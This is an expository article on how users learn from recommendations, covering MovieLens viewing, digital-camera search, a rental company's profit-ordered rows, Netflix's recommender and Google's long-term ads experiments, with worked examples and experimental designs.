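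Laboratory work also suggests that attitudes to uncertainty are not fixed. In *Human exploration strategically balances approaching and avoiding uncertainty*, participants repeatedly chose which of two tables to explore. They sometimes approached uncertainty and sometimes avoided it, and the difference in uncertainty between the tables predicted their choices better than how much they could expect to learn or how often they had seen each table. However, the participants were exploring to learn, whereas someone choosing a film for the evening mostly wants a good film.

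### The loop, link by link

A viewer who dislikes uncertainty may still become less likely to watch a film as she grows surer about it, if she also comes to expect less of it. Suppose the experiment's associations between beliefs and viewing are causal, so that each extra star of expected rating adds 1.1 points to the chance of watching a film and complete uncertainty subtracts 3.0. If watching *The Godfather* lowers a viewer's uncertainty about *Part II* by 0.14 and leaves her expected rating unchanged, her chance of watching *Part II* rises by 0.42 points. If she was disappointed and now expects one star less, her chance falls by 0.68 points despite the lower uncertainty. A drop of about 0.4 stars would cancel the gain. Users' expectations were wrong by 0.61 stars on average in the later data, so disappointments that large must be fairly common.

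The table sets out what the loop requires and what the MovieLens data provide.

| Link | Evidence from MovieLens | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Recommending a film makes people more likely to watch it | The site recommended films chosen at random from closely matched sets | Randomised |
| Watching a film makes people surer about similar films | Users were surer about films near those they had watched | Correlational |
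| A good or bad experience changes what people expect of similar films | Expected ratings were slightly closer for similar films, but there was no test of how they change | Assumed |
| People watch more of what they expect to like and are surer about | Beliefs predicted viewing | Correlational |
| The new beliefs last until people next choose a similar film | None | Assumed |

Aridor and colleagues could also have tested the loop as a whole. Because they assigned films to sets at random, some control films had many close neighbours in the recommendation set and others had few. If the loop works, users should have watched more of the control films with many such neighbours, after adjusting for each film's total number of neighbours. Their draft doesn't include this comparison. Competition for viewers' time could hide the effect, because a user who watches a recommended crime film tonight doesn't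 watch another one.

We can still roughly estimate the size of the loop by assuming the correlations are causal. For every 1,000 films recommended, the information effect adds about 18 viewings. If each viewing lowers uncertainty about ten similar films by 0.14, the chance of watching each of them rises by 0.42 percentage points. The 18 viewings then lead to about 0.8 more, which adds 4% to the immediate effect. With 50 similar films, the addition would be about 20%. If the average-distance coefficient is the right one, uncertainty falls by only 0.004 per film, and the addition is about 1% even with 100 similar films.

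These figures leave out changes in expected ratings and cover only viewing during a study of about six months. The same coefficients would imply a larger feedback loop among newcomers, whom the experiment excluded, because watching a fourth crime film changes both the average and the nearest distance much more for someone who has watched only three.

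## Camera shoppers who learn while they search

The MovieLens surveys show how sure people were about films, but not whether disappointment with one film lowered their expectations of the next. Shopping records can help, because they show where a shopper looks after seeing a poor product. In *You Can Lead a Horse to Water*, Hodgson and Lewis (2025) use records of people shopping for digital cameras to estimate how much a shopper infers about one camera from another. An earlier draft with the same title (Hodgson and Lewis, 2020) describes the data and the model in detail.

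### Where shoppers looked next

The data come from ComScore, which tracks the browsing of people who have installed its software. They cover 967 people who looked for a digital camera between August and December 2010. They include the camera each person bought and every page about a single camera that she opened on shop, manufacturer and review sites. Hodgson and Lewis describe 357 cameras by price, zoom, resolution and display size. The average shopper viewed between five and six cameras, and first saw the one she bought about four fifths of the way through her search.

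As the camera shoppers searched, the cameras they viewed became more like the one they eventually bought, even when that camera is left out of the calculation. Consecutive cameras also became more similar, with the average price difference between them falling from about 60% of a standard deviation to less than 50%. This behavior differs from the standard economic model of search, in which inspecting one product reveals nothing about any other. In that model, a shopper ranks the products at the start and works down the list, so what she finds affects when she stops but not which product she inspects next.

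Narrowing alone is weak evidence of learning, since a shopper might have settled on a budget. People's behavior after viewing a disappointing camera is more informative. The records don't show who was disappointed, so Hodgson and Lewis calculated how often people who viewed a camera went on to buy it, and compared that rate with the rate for cameras with similar attributes. If the camera's rate was lower, it probably had a fault that its specifications don't reveal.

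Shoppers took larger steps away from these rarely purchased cameras. The table shows how much larger the next step was, as a share of the average step, after a camera that scored one standard deviation lower on this measure.

| Attribute | All page views | Without repeat views of the same camera |
|---|---|---|
| Price | 12% | 5% (not significant) |
| Resolution | 39% | 24% |
| Zoom | 12% | 10% |
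| Display size | 38% | 16% |

Repeat views matter because a shopper who likes a camera may open another page about it, which counts as a step of zero. Without repeat views, the effects shrink, and the price effect could be due to chance.

Rarely purchased cameras might also be unusual, with few close neighbours, which would make any step away from them long. Hodgson and Lewis adjust for this and, reassuringly, find in one check that steps towards such cameras were no larger than usual. A harder problem is that the records list the pages people opened but not the links on those pages. If a shop's page for an unpopular camera linked to bestsellers of a different type, the shop's recommendations may have caused some of the large steps.

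### A model of what to inspect next

The model gives each shopper Gaussian beliefs like those of the film viewers, so a surprise about one camera changes her expectations of its neighbours. In the film study by Aridor and colleagues, people learn a good's value by consuming it, whereas the camera shopper learns it by opening a page. A camera with attributes X is worth

u = m(X) + ξ + ε

to her. Here m(X) is the value she gets from cameras of that type, which she doesn't fully know at the start. The *product effect* ξ is whatever makes this camera better or worse for everyone than its attributes suggest, such as a poor lens. The last term, ε, is a quirk of her own taste that concerns only this camera.

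She learns the total but not how it divides. If a compact camera disappoints her, she may dislike compact cameras or this one may have a poor lens. She therefore applies only part of the surprise to other cameras of the same type. That part depends on how much m, ξ and ε vary, and the draft's estimates imply

20.2² / (20.2² + 24.9² + 3.9²) ≈ 0.39.

If the first camera a shopper views is worth 10 points less than she expected, she lowers her estimate by 3.9 points for a camera with identical attributes, by 3.1 points for one that differs by one standard deviation in resolution, and hardly at all for one that differs by one standard deviation in price. By these estimates, a shopper who has a bad experience with a cheap camera learns a lot about other cheap cameras but almost nothing about expensive ones.

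To decide what to open next, she gives each unseen camera a score:

score = expected value of the better of u and the best camera so far − cost of inspecting.

The shopper opens the page with the highest score if that score exceeds the value of the best camera she has found. Otherwise she stops searching and buys either that camera or nothing.

Suppose the best camera the shopper has found so far is worth 5 to her, and inspecting another costs 0.5. She expects two unseen cameras to be worth 4 each. One is certain to be worth 4, so she has no reason to inspect it. The other is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. If she inspects it, she gets 7 half the time and otherwise falls back on the camera worth 5, which averages 6, or 5.5 after the inspection cost. That is more than 5, so she inspects it. Uncertainty attracts this shopper because she can inspect a camera without buying it, whereas it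 deters a film viewer, who has to spend her evening on whatever she picks.

The shopper in the draft looks only one step ahead. The library record of the 2025 article lists approximate dynamic programming and neural networks among its subjects, so the shopper in the published version probably plans further ahead.

### Working backwards from clicks

Hodgson and Lewis did not survey shoppers about their expectations, so they infer beliefs from behaviour. They infer people's initial expectations from the cameras they open first, and each camera's product effect from the share of viewers who buy it. They infer how far people generalise from what they open after a surprisingly good or bad camera. If people avoid similar cameras after a bad one, a faster drop in avoidance as the difference in resolution grows means that they generalise over a narrower range.

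The inspection cost includes a random part, so the choice rule gives a probability for every possible next click. For any set of parameter values, the researchers simulate how much a shopper might have liked each camera she viewed, calculate the probability of her whole path and purchase in each simulation, and average these probabilities. They then use Markov chain Monte Carlo, which samples parameter values more often the better they explain the data. When they estimated the model on searches by simulated shoppers with known parameters, the estimates were close to the true values.

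The researchers also estimated a version in which shoppers do not generalise. Simulated shoppers in that version neither converged on the camera they bought nor took larger steps after rarely purchased ones, whereas shoppers in the full model did both. The full model gets the direction of these effects right, but perhaps not their size. For resolution and display size, the simulated effects are less than a sixth of the real ones, even without repeat views. (The draft describes the units of the two sets of results differently, so this may be partly a matter of scale.)

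A more serious weakness is that every shopper in the model starts with the same expectations. A wildlife photographer who already knows she needs a long zoom will open one long-zoom camera after another. The model can only attribute this to learning during the search, so it may overestimate learning. Hodgson and Lewis acknowledge in a footnote that such differences between shoppers could account for their estimate. These differences less easily explain the larger steps after rarely purchased cameras, because that analysis compares steps taken by the same shopper.

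Laboratory evidence suggests that people can search this way. In *Space Exploration* (2026), participants received a simple description of how the payoffs of similar options were correlated, and their searches closely matched those of a rational searcher. Camera shoppers get no such description and must already have some idea of which cameras are similar in value.

### What the learning is worth

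To measure the value of learning, Hodgson and Lewis simulated 20,000 shoppers who wrongly believed that viewing one camera taught them nothing about others. Each viewed as many cameras as she would have with correct beliefs, but ended up with a camera worth about 12% less to her. These shoppers would have had to view about 25% more cameras to do as well as shoppers who learned.

The published abstract also gives the loss in consumer welfare as 12%, and an intermediate version of *You Can Lead a Horse to Water* gives 13%. But in the draft, that figure assumes a fixed number of views. When shoppers could choose when to stop, those who didn't learn searched a little longer, and their loss after search costs was 5.6%.

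Generalising too much is also harmful. A shopper who thinks all cameras are perfectly correlated lowers her expectations of every camera equally after a bad one, so she knows no more about where to look than someone who doesn't generalise.

The 12% can't be converted into dollars because the model measures utility relative to buying nothing, and its price coefficient combines people's dislike of paying more with the higher quality they expect from expensive cameras. The figure compares people who learn across products with people who can't, so it doesn't measure the effect of changing a recommender policy, which would affect only what people learn.

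### How one bad camera can hide nine good ones

Suppose a shopper expects compact cameras to be worth 6 to her and larger ones 5. A shop sells ten compact cameras. Nine would be worth 8 to her, but the shop recommends the tenth, which has a terrible lens and would be worth nothing to her.

The camera falls short of her expectation by 6. She doesn't know whether the problem is this camera or compact cameras in general, so she lowers her expectation for the other nine by 40% of the shortfall, or 2.4, to 3.6. That percentage is close to the proportion in the draft's estimates. She then turns to the larger cameras, finds one worth 5, and buys it if looking further doesn't seem worth the trouble. She has lost 3 points by reasoning sensibly from a misleading example. If the shop had shown her any of the other nine instead, she would have been pleasantly surprised and stayed with compact cameras.

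Hodgson and Lewis simulated this by showing each shopper one camera before she began searching. She still had to incur the usual inspection cost to buy it, so the recommendation gave her information without making that camera easier to buy. Shoppers did better when the camera was typical for its attributes, with a product effect near zero, than when it was moderately better or worse. After seeing an unusually bad camera, they avoided others with similar attributes, while an unusually good one led them to search similar cameras that were not as good. Recommending a camera that was better than similar ones could therefore reduce welfare, by up to 2.5%. The loss disappeared when the camera was so good that nearly everyone should buy it.

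More information can hurt shoppers on average here because they treat the recommended camera as a random example of its type, when it is an extreme one. A shopper who knew that the platform picked extreme examples could correct for this, as the consumer does in *Recommendations with Costly Verification*. The size of the loss therefore depends on how well shoppers understand the platform's policy, which these data do not show.

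A platform could exploit the way shoppers learn while they search. In the draft's example, a shopper expects higher-priced products to be better. Product A is the cheapest and is worth 0.6 to her, while C is the most expensive and is worth 1.2. B costs nearly as much as C but is worth only 0.2. The platform earns most on A, so it gains by showing her B first. If it shows her A, she finds what she expected, goes on to C and buys that. If it shows her B, she concludes that C is probably poor as well, inspects A next and buys it.

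This works only when inspecting products takes moderate effort. If it takes almost no effort, she looks at everything and buys C. If it takes a great deal, she buys whatever she sees first, so the platform can show her A. A platform would also need to know which products are surprisingly bad, but Hodgson and Lewis identified such cameras using data from fewer than a thousand shoppers.

An evaluator who looked only at sales of the promoted product, B, would see little change and miss A's gain and C's loss. In a model without learning, showing people B could only move sales towards B, so sales of A would never rise.

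### What to recommend to someone who is still learning

The draft also simulates recommending cameras in pairs, for a platform that wants to help shoppers. It compares 1,000 random pairs, with 1,000 simulated searches for each. The best pairs came from crowded parts of the catalogue, where each camera is informative about many others, and the two cameras were far apart, so the second did not repeat information from the first. With product effects of zero, simulated shoppers found cameras worth 9% more to them after the best pair than after the worst. When they could choose when to stop, informative pairs also shortened their searches.

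The 2025 article adds that the best recommendations for consumers depend on competition between platforms as well as on learning. The results for pairs suggest one possible reason. If a shopper has already seen several compact cameras on one site, she would learn more from a second site that showed her something different. But the second site may have little incentive to do so, because she can use what she learns there to buy elsewhere.

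In *Recommending Products When Consumers Learn Their Preference Weights*, Dzyabura and Hauser model shoppers who discover how much they care about each attribute. A car buyer may realise after some test drives that she undervalued trunk space and overvalued sunroofs. This changes what she expects of every car with a large trunk or a sunroof, however different the cars are in other respects. In the camera model, by contrast, what a shopper learns about resolution hardly changes what she expects of cameras at a very different price.

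When people learn in this way, the product with the highest predicted value may be the wrong one to recommend. Suppose a buyer cares about either trunk space or a sunroof, but neither she nor the dealer knows which. There are three cars:

- The plain car has neither feature and is worth 6 to her.
- The car with the large trunk is worth 10 if trunk space is what she cares about, and 0 otherwise.
- The car with the sunroof is worth 10 if a sunroof is what she cares about, and 0 otherwise.

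She has time for two test drives and won't buy a car she hasn't driven. The plain car has the highest predicted value, 6, compared with 5 for each of the other two. If the dealer recommends the plain car, she learns nothing about her preferences from driving it. On her second drive she tries one of the other two, which is worth 10 to her half the time. Otherwise she buys the plain car, so she averages 8. If the dealer instead recommends the car with the large trunk, she either loves it or discovers that she wants the sunroof and drives that car next, so she always ends up with a car worth 10.

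The advantage depends on the second drive. If she had time for only one, the plain car would be the better recommendation, by 6 points to 5. A dealer who judged each recommendation by how much the buyer liked that car would choose the plain one even when she had time for two drives, and would leave her 2 points worse off. Measuring a film recommendation only by its gain on the next choice has the same problem.

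### Looking at a camera and watching a film

Unlike the MovieLens users, the camera shoppers never stated their beliefs, and nobody randomised what they saw. The recommendations exist only in the simulations, and Hodgson and Lewis suggest testing the results on data in which real recommendations vary.

The model also assumes that a shopper learns exactly what a camera is worth to her by opening its page, which overstates how much a product page reveals. Hanzroh, who uses camera-search data from the same source, assumes instead that searching gives a shopper only a noisy indication of how well a camera suits her. In that model, retailers with better information are better able to steer shoppers and profit from them. On MovieLens, the nearest equivalent to opening a product page is visiting a film's detail page. Watching a film, or using a camera for a year, should teach people much more than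 viewing its page.

Lower uncertainty makes a shopper less inclined to inspect another compact camera but makes a film viewer more willing to watch another crime film, so we can't conclude that the feedback loop is stronger for films. Only the effect of good and bad surprises on expected value has the same direction for shoppers and viewers.

Timing matters more for the choice between static and dynamic evaluation. The camera shopper does all her learning before she buys, so an ordinary A/B test of a few weeks would capture the effect of that learning if the test recorded what people finally bought and how well it suited them. The claim that firms should track later consumption concerns beliefs that outlast a purchase, and someone who has just bought a camera may not need another for years. The 12% therefore doesn't measure how much a streaming service would miss by ending a test early.

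Buying only once also makes a mistake final. The shopper who gave up on compact cameras after one bad lens gets no chance to find out that she was wrong. A film viewer chooses again next week, so she has more chances to correct a mistake or repeat it. If one bad crime film convinces her that she dislikes the genre, she will avoid the films that would change her mind, and the mistake may last until a friend or a recommender gets her to watch another.

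## Alternative recommenders on two commercial video services

The choice of recommender matters more to a company that rents out films or sells subscriptions than to a free site like MovieLens. Researchers have used data from two such companies to estimate what would happen if each switched to a different recommender.

### Random films at random prices

Zhang, Ferreira and colleagues (2021), in *Welfare Properties of Profit Maximizing Recommender Systems*, ran an experiment with a telecommunications company that rents films through customers' televisions. Customers browse rows of film covers. The films at the left end of a row are the most *salient*, because the cursor starts there and people in that country read from left to right.

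For 26 weeks the company added a row called "Good Deals" to the screens of more than 600,000 households. The researchers randomly divided the company's 270 best-selling films into six sets of 45, one for each month. Each household saw 15 films from the month's set, in random order. The researchers also randomly assigned households to see these films either at the usual price or at cost, which was 25% lower on average. A film's position and price therefore did not depend on its quality or on which household saw it.

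The researchers measured price sensitivity by the *price elasticity of demand*. An elasticity of −0.3 means that a 1% rise in price reduces sales by about 0.3%. They estimated the elasticity from each film's weekly sales at the two prices, allowing for differences between films, weeks and types of subscription. From the third slot onwards, it was about −0.30 for premium subscribers and −0.76 for standard ones. Customers were slightly less sensitive to price in the first two slots, where both figures were about 0.07 closer to zero. This difference is 0.12 if only the first slot counts as salient, but 0.05 and no longer statistically significant if the first three do.

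The published regression has no separate term for position, so a slot that raised sales equally at both prices could also produce a difference like this. The raw counts are more reassuring, because they show the discount attracting customers only further along the row. In the first two slots, customers rented 195 films at the usual price and 183 at the discount, but in the next six they rented 394 and 501. The effect of position came mainly from films that were popular, highly rated or recent, so the company could not make people more willing to pay for an obscure film by putting it first.

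### Why the company and its customers want different orders

Zhang and colleagues explain the conflict with a model of a monopolist that has two films and two slots and sets its own prices. In an invented example that follows their model, the films cost the company $1.80 and $2.30 per rental. At a price of p dollars, either film sells

- 1,000 × (p/2)^−3 rentals in the ordinary slot, where the elasticity is −3
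- 1,000 × (p/2)^−2 rentals in the salient slot, where the elasticity is −2.

With an elasticity of −e, the most profitable price is cost × e/(e − 1). The company therefore charges one and a half times the cost in the ordinary slot and twice the cost in the salient one. *Consumer surplus* is the most buyers would have paid minus what they paid, and total welfare is consumer surplus plus profit.

| Film in the salient slot | Profit | Consumer surplus | Total welfare |
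|---|---|---|---|
| The one that costs $1.80 | $780 | $1,447 | $2,227 |
| The one that costs $2.30 | $801 | $1,418 | $2,219 |

Moving the costlier film into the salient slot raises the company's profit by $211, compared with $190 for the cheaper film. Customers gain $534 if the costlier film is moved there and $562 if the cheaper one is. The company promotes the costlier film, which earns it $21 more but leaves its customers $29 worse off than promoting the cheaper one would. With these elasticities, the interests of the company and its customers are certain to conflict if both films' costs lie between about $1.78 and $2.37. If both costs are below that range, everyone prefers the costlier film in the salient slot, and if both are above it, everyone prefers the cheaper one. There would be no conflict if customers were equally sensitive to price in both slots, and the conflict grows with the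 difference in sensitivity.

### What ordering for profit costs customers

To estimate the size of the conflict, Zhang and colleagues simulated 1,000 random rows of 15 films, using the elasticities from the experiment. They kept every film at its usual price, so the simulated company could choose only the order. They compared the order that maximised profit with the one that maximised consumer surplus and the one that maximised total welfare.

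| Comparison | Average loss |
|---|---|
| Consumer surplus, if the company orders for profit instead of for consumer surplus | 8.44% |
| Profit, if it orders for consumer surplus instead of for profit | 7.17% |
| Total welfare, if it orders for profit instead of for total welfare | 2.07% |
| Total welfare, if it orders for consumer surplus instead of for total welfare | 1.62% |

For some sets of films, ordering them for profit reduced customers' surplus by as much as 28.7% and total welfare by as much as 12.2%.

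These percentages are less reliable than the experiment behind them. The model requires elasticities below −1, because otherwise the company could always earn more by raising its price. But the estimates all lie between −1 and 0. If elasticity stayed constant in that range, consumer surplus would be infinite, because demand would fall too slowly as the price rose. Getting a finite figure requires a further assumption, such as a highest price that anyone would pay, and the percentage loss depends on that assumption.

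The 8.44% is also a comparison between the profit-maximising order and an ideal that no customer is likely to be offered. Zhang and colleagues also compared the profit-maximising order with simpler methods, including lists of the best-selling and highest-rated films and a recommender that matched films to a customer's favourite genre. It gave customers about as much surplus as these methods did and produced more total welfare. The comparison with the lists had the same result when the researchers assumed elasticities between −1 and −2 and let the company set prices. So a company that switched from a bestseller list to a profit-maximising recommender might not harm its customers, though it would miss a chance to help them.

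### What the customers could have learned

The experiment belongs in the cell of the two-by-two table where only beliefs adjust. The order was random, so rentals didn't affect what the company showed next, but households had six months to form an opinion of the row. The simulation belongs in the cell where both beliefs and data are fixed, because it applies an elasticity averaged over those six months to a single round of purchases.

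The effect of position seems to have faded during the experiment. In the first four months, premium subscribers' elasticity was about 0.13 closer to zero in the first two slots than in the others. After that the difference was −0.04, a change significant only at the 10% level. Zhang and colleagues suggest that customers learned to tell good films from bad ones in the salient slots.

Few households could have learned this by renting, because the row produced only 2,238 rentals, fewer than four per thousand households. They may have learned it from browsing, or the new row may have lost its novelty. Households that saw the usual prices may also have noticed that "Good Deals" contained no deals.

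Anything the customers learned was about a random order, in which a film's position is unrelated to its quality. If a company ordered films for profit, its customers could learn something different.

### Netflix without its recommender

Netflix subscribers pay nothing extra for each title, so researchers cannot use prices to measure what a title is worth to a viewer. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues, 2025) instead estimates how much a recommendation raises the chance that someone watches a title. The researchers, most of whom worked for Netflix, used 35 days of viewing data from about two million American users, who could choose from about 7,000 titles.

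In their model, a user watches one title a day or nothing. The value of title j to user i on day t is

v(i,j,t) = taste(i,t) · attributes(j) + bonus(j, place on the page),

plus a random term. The attributes are a list of numbers estimated from what people watch, and a neural network works out each user's tastes from her viewing history. The bonus applies only if Netflix recommends the title, and it depends on how prominently the title appears. The value of watching nothing is set to zero, so the probability that she watches title j is

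exp(v(i,j,t)) / (1 + Σₖ exp(v(i,k,t))).

The recommender varies some of its choices at random to gather data. The researchers use this variation to separate the effect of a recommendation from the effect of taste. They compare users who had similar data in the recommender but saw different recommendations by chance.

A separate experiment tested the model on eight groups of about a million users each. For five weeks, each group saw more titles from one category, such as films, and fewer from outside it. The experiment measured what people watched instead of the titles that had become less prominent, including how often they watched nothing. The model's predictions had a correlation of 0.86 with the results. This is good evidence that the model predicts substitution well, but the changes were no larger than those in Netflix's routine tests, and replacing the whole recommender would be a much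 bigger change.

The table shows the simulated effects of doing so. Engagement is the chance that a user watches anything on a given day. Concentration is the sum of the titles' squared shares of viewing, so it rises when a few titles account for more of the viewing.

| Replacement | Engagement | Concentration |
|---|---|---|
| Random titles | −16% | −2.5% |
| The most popular titles | −12% | +42.5% |
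| Matrix factorisation, the main method of about 2015 | −4% | +37.5% |

The researchers did not tune the matrix factorisation, so a well-tuned version might lose less than 4%. They make no claim about consumer welfare because the model describes what people choose but does not explain why recommendations influence them.

### Selection, exposure and targeting

Zielnicki and colleagues also ask why people who receive a recommendation for a title are so much more likely to watch it than an average user who doesn't. Suppose an average user has a 1 in 1,000 chance of watching a title tonight, and a recommendation triples the odds. The users Netflix chooses for this title like that sort of thing, and would have a 20 in 1,000 chance even without the recommendation. With it, their chance is about 58 in 1,000. The difference of 57 has three parts:

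- *Selection* accounts for 19, because the chosen users were already more likely to watch.
- *Exposure* accounts for 2, which is what the recommendation would add for an average user.
- *Targeting* accounts for the other 36, which is how much more the recommendation adds for the chosen users.

In the Netflix data, selection accounted for 51.3% of the difference, exposure for 6.8% and targeting for 41.9%. Targeting added the most for moderately popular titles. With matrix factorisation, the three parts would be about equal.

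Here, unlike on MovieLens, "exposure" means the whole effect of recommending a title to an average user, including anything she learns from the recommendation. The model gives every user the same bonus for a given title and place on the page, so the chosen users respond more only because their tastes already bring them closer to watching the title. The model cannot represent any stronger effect that recommendations may have on people who are unsure about a title.

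The simulated replacements belong in the cell where both beliefs and data are fixed. They change what users see but keep the bonus that Zielnicki and colleagues estimated under the current recommender. The viewing histories that determine users' tastes also come from that recommender, and the data for the matrix factorisation presumably do too.

### If beliefs adjusted over months

The table shows how the estimates would probably change.

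| Static estimate | What would adjust | Likely change |
|---|---|---|
| The rental company earns more by ordering films for profit than for its customers | How far customers rely on the first slots | Smaller advantage |
| Ordering for profit costs customers 8.44% of their surplus | How far customers rely on the first slots | Either direction |
| Simpler recommenders reduce Netflix viewing by 4% to 16% | Trust in recommendations | Larger losses |
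| Simpler recommenders reduce Netflix viewing by 4% to 16% | What viewers know about the titles | Either direction |

To see why the first two rows differ, suppose customers rent the first film in the row half the time and search for another the rest of the time. If the company arranges the row for customers' benefit, the first film gives them a surplus of $3 and earns the company $1. If it arranges the row for profit, the first film gives them a surplus of $2 and earns the company $2. A film they find by searching always earns the company $1. At first, arranging the row for profit earns the company an average of 50 cents more per rental and costs the customer an average of 50 cents.

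If customers learn how good the first film usually is, those who see the customer-friendly order always take it, and those who see the profit-maximising order always search. The company earns $1 either way, so the profit-maximising order no longer earns it more. How much customers lose under that order depends on how well they do by searching. If a film they find gives them $2.80 after allowing for the trouble of looking, they lose 20 cents compared with the customer-friendly order. If it gives them $2.20, they lose 80 cents, which is more than they lost before they learned.

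Zhang and colleagues conclude that both the company's gain and the customers' loss shrink over repeated visits. They assume that customers who have lost out rely less on the salient slots, and they compare the two orders at that lower level of reliance. But under the customer-friendly order, customers would have no reason to become wary. When beliefs adjust separately under each order, the conclusion about the company's gain still holds, but the one about the customers' loss may not. The company would also keep some of its advantage because new customers haven't yet learned to rely less on the salient slots.

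All of this assumes that customers notice. Ghanem, Leitner and Jannach (2022), in *Balancing Consumer and Business Value of Recommender Systems*, base their simulations on the concern that people accept profit-driven recommendations at first but lose trust later. However, *The impact of profit incentives on the relevance of online recommendations*, by Panniello, Hill and Gorgoglione, reports a randomised field experiment in which balancing relevance against profit increased purchases without affecting trust. Customers used to bestseller lists may have little to notice, since Zhang and colleagues estimate that those lists serve them no better.

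At Netflix, the effect of trust is easier to predict. A subscriber who notices that her recommendations have become random should pay less attention to them, so the bonus would shrink and viewing would fall further. Zielnicki and colleagues make this point and call their estimated losses likely lower bounds. People also seem to judge a recommender quickly. In *Inferring trust in recommendation systems from brain, behavioural, and physiological data* (2025), a laboratory study with songs, participants' trust depended on the system's accuracy within the first ten trials and then stayed steady. But they had no earlier reason to trust the system, and a long-standing Netflix subscriber might take longer to stop trusting its recommendations. She might also learn to search for herself, which would offset some of the loss.

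The effect of what viewers learn about the titles is harder to predict. Subscribers who lost the current recommender would at first still know what they had discovered through it. This knowledge would become less useful as new titles replaced familiar ones, and the loss would grow if viewers learned less from the simpler recommender. But Netflix viewers might recover some of the loss by exploring on their own, since in the simulated catalogue of 200 items, recommendations helped users less when they could infer more from their own experience.

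Learning also affects how to interpret the 51.3% attributed to selection, some of which may be a delayed effect of earlier recommendations. If Netflix recommends *The Godfather* to a viewer and she enjoys it enough to watch the sequel later, the model treats her interest in the sequel as part of her taste. If earlier recommendations mostly led to good experiences, the static estimate understates their effect.

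*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) points out that the training data would also change, and that a system learns little about categories it rarely shows. A matrix factorisation trained on its own past recommendations might therefore perform worse than one trained on data from Netflix's current system, which would increase the 4% loss. This is likely but not certain, since the new data would also be more recent.

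### The data the services would need

Netflix already runs tests long enough for some learning to take place. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of about 8.6 million subscribers in which the company kept some users on an old version of its recommender for 60 days while the others received every update. The updates increased viewing hours by 0.37% and days with any viewing by 0.21%, and the weekly effects held steady or grew.

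The growing effects are consistent with viewers learning to trust a better recommender. But Netflix kept releasing improvements throughout the test, so the effects could have grown without any change in beliefs. In the paper's model, users' response to a recommendation is assumed to stay the same over the 60 days.

To separate the two explanations, Netflix could keep small groups on fixed recommenders of different quality for a year and repeat its prominence experiment within each group every few months. If trust had fallen in a group, giving a randomly chosen title a better place on the page would raise its viewing less than before. To measure what viewers had learned about titles, Netflix would have to ask them what they expect of titles they haven't seen, as MovieLens did, or show every group the same titles and compare their choices. Returning everyone to the normal recommender would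 not be enough, because it would recommend different titles to viewers with different histories. Netflix would also need to count cancellations, because viewing among current subscribers doesn't include people who have left.

The rental company would need to assign some households to the profit-maximising order and others to the customer-friendly one, and keep randomising prices within each group. It should record rentals and visits across the whole service, because customers who stop trusting one row may rent from another or stop renting. It should also analyse new customers separately.

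Such a test would need about 30,000 rentals, roughly 14 times as many as the original experiment. The estimated change in the effect of position had a standard error of 0.097. An 80% chance of detecting that a difference of 0.074 had completely disappeared would require a standard error of about 0.026.

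## Google's experiments on how users learn about advertisements

Google had already run tests of this kind on its search advertisements. Advertisers pay Google when someone clicks. To make a profit, Google sets a recommender policy that determines which advertisements each person sees and how many. In *Focus on the Long-Term* (2015), the Google researchers Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang measured how months of better or worse advertisements changed people's willingness to click, and Google changed its policy as a result.

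### How people stop seeing advertisements

A woman searches for a plumber, clicks an advertisement, and lands on a directory that lists no plumbers in her town. She could learn this only by clicking, so the advertisement was an experience good. After a few more clicks like this, she expects little from the advertisements at the top of the page and skips to the ordinary results. Hohnhold and colleagues call this *ads blindness*. They use *ads sightedness* for the opposite effect, in which good advertisements lead her to expect more and click more often.

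*Banner Ads Considered Harmful*, an essay on the website Gwern.net, quotes the equation that the Google paper uses to break down revenue:

revenue = users × (tasks/user) × (searches/task) × (ads/search) × (clicks/ad) × (price/click).

Showing more ads per search immediately lowers clicks per ad, because the system has already placed the best candidates and the extra ones are worse. Ad blindness then lowers clicks per ad further over the following weeks, and it affects good ads as well as bad ones.

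### Why an ordinary A/B test mixes the two effects

In the notation used earlier for policies (π) and beliefs (b), and leaving training data aside, the dynamic effect of the change is the sum of two parts:

- immediate effect = Y(π₁, b₀(t)) − Y(π₀, b₀(t))
- learning = Y(π₁, b₁(t)) − Y(π₁, b₀(t)).

A long A/B test measures only the sum of the immediate effect and the effect of users' learning, and the immediate effect changes over time. Suppose the immediate effect of extra advertisements is to raise revenue by 8% in October and by 14% in December, when people are buying presents, but by December learning has reduced revenue by 5%. The test will show a gain of about 8% in both months, so nobody will notice the effect of learning.

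In a companion post, *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (2015), the same researchers say they found it basically impossible to correct for such changes with a statistical model. Too many things can alter the immediate effect, including updates to other parts of the system, and the learning is often much smaller. They changed the experiment's design instead.

### Giving both groups the same advertisements

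The *post-period* design has three stages:

1. Both groups get the old policy, to check that they behave alike.
2. One group gets the new policy for several months, while the other stays on the old one.
3. Both groups get the old policy again.

In the last stage, both groups see advertisements chosen in the same way on the same days, so any difference in their clicks must come from what happened to them earlier. In the notation above, the design measures Y(π₀, b₁) − Y(π₀, b₀), the effect of learning under the old policy. The effect may be somewhat different under the new policy. The researchers also get no results until the treatment ends, and users presumably start to unlearn as soon as the old advertisements return.

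The companion design avoids the wait. Google identified users by cookies, small files that a website stores in a browser. One group of cookies gets the new policy every day. Each day the researchers also draw a fresh group from a large pool that normally gets the old policy, and give it the new policy for that day only. Both groups see the new policy on the same date, but the first has been seeing it for weeks and the second is new to it. The difference between the groups is the learning term, which the researchers can track from day to day.

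They used this comparison to follow ten changes to the number or ranking of advertisements. After each change, users' willingness to click rose or fell towards a new level, depending on the average quality of the advertisements they had seen. Exponential curves with the same learning rate fitted all ten changes reasonably well, so users closed a roughly constant share of the remaining gap to the new level each week.

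### A gain that becomes a loss

Suppose the old policy shows 2,000 advertisements per 1,000 searches. People click 5% of them, and each click earns $1, so revenue is $100. The new policy shows 3,000 advertisements. The click rate drops immediately to 3.6%, but revenue rises to $108. Ad blindness will eventually reduce clicks by a further 12%, and half of that reduction occurs every four weeks.

| Time on the new policy | Old policy | New policy, fresh group | New policy, long-exposed group | Learning |
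|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | $100 | $108 | $108.0 | 0 |
| 4 weeks | $100 | $108 | $101.5 | −6% |
| 8 weeks | $100 | $108 | $98.3 | −9% |
| 12 weeks | $100 | $108 | $96.7 | −10.5% |
| Eventually | $100 | $108 | $95.0 | −12% |

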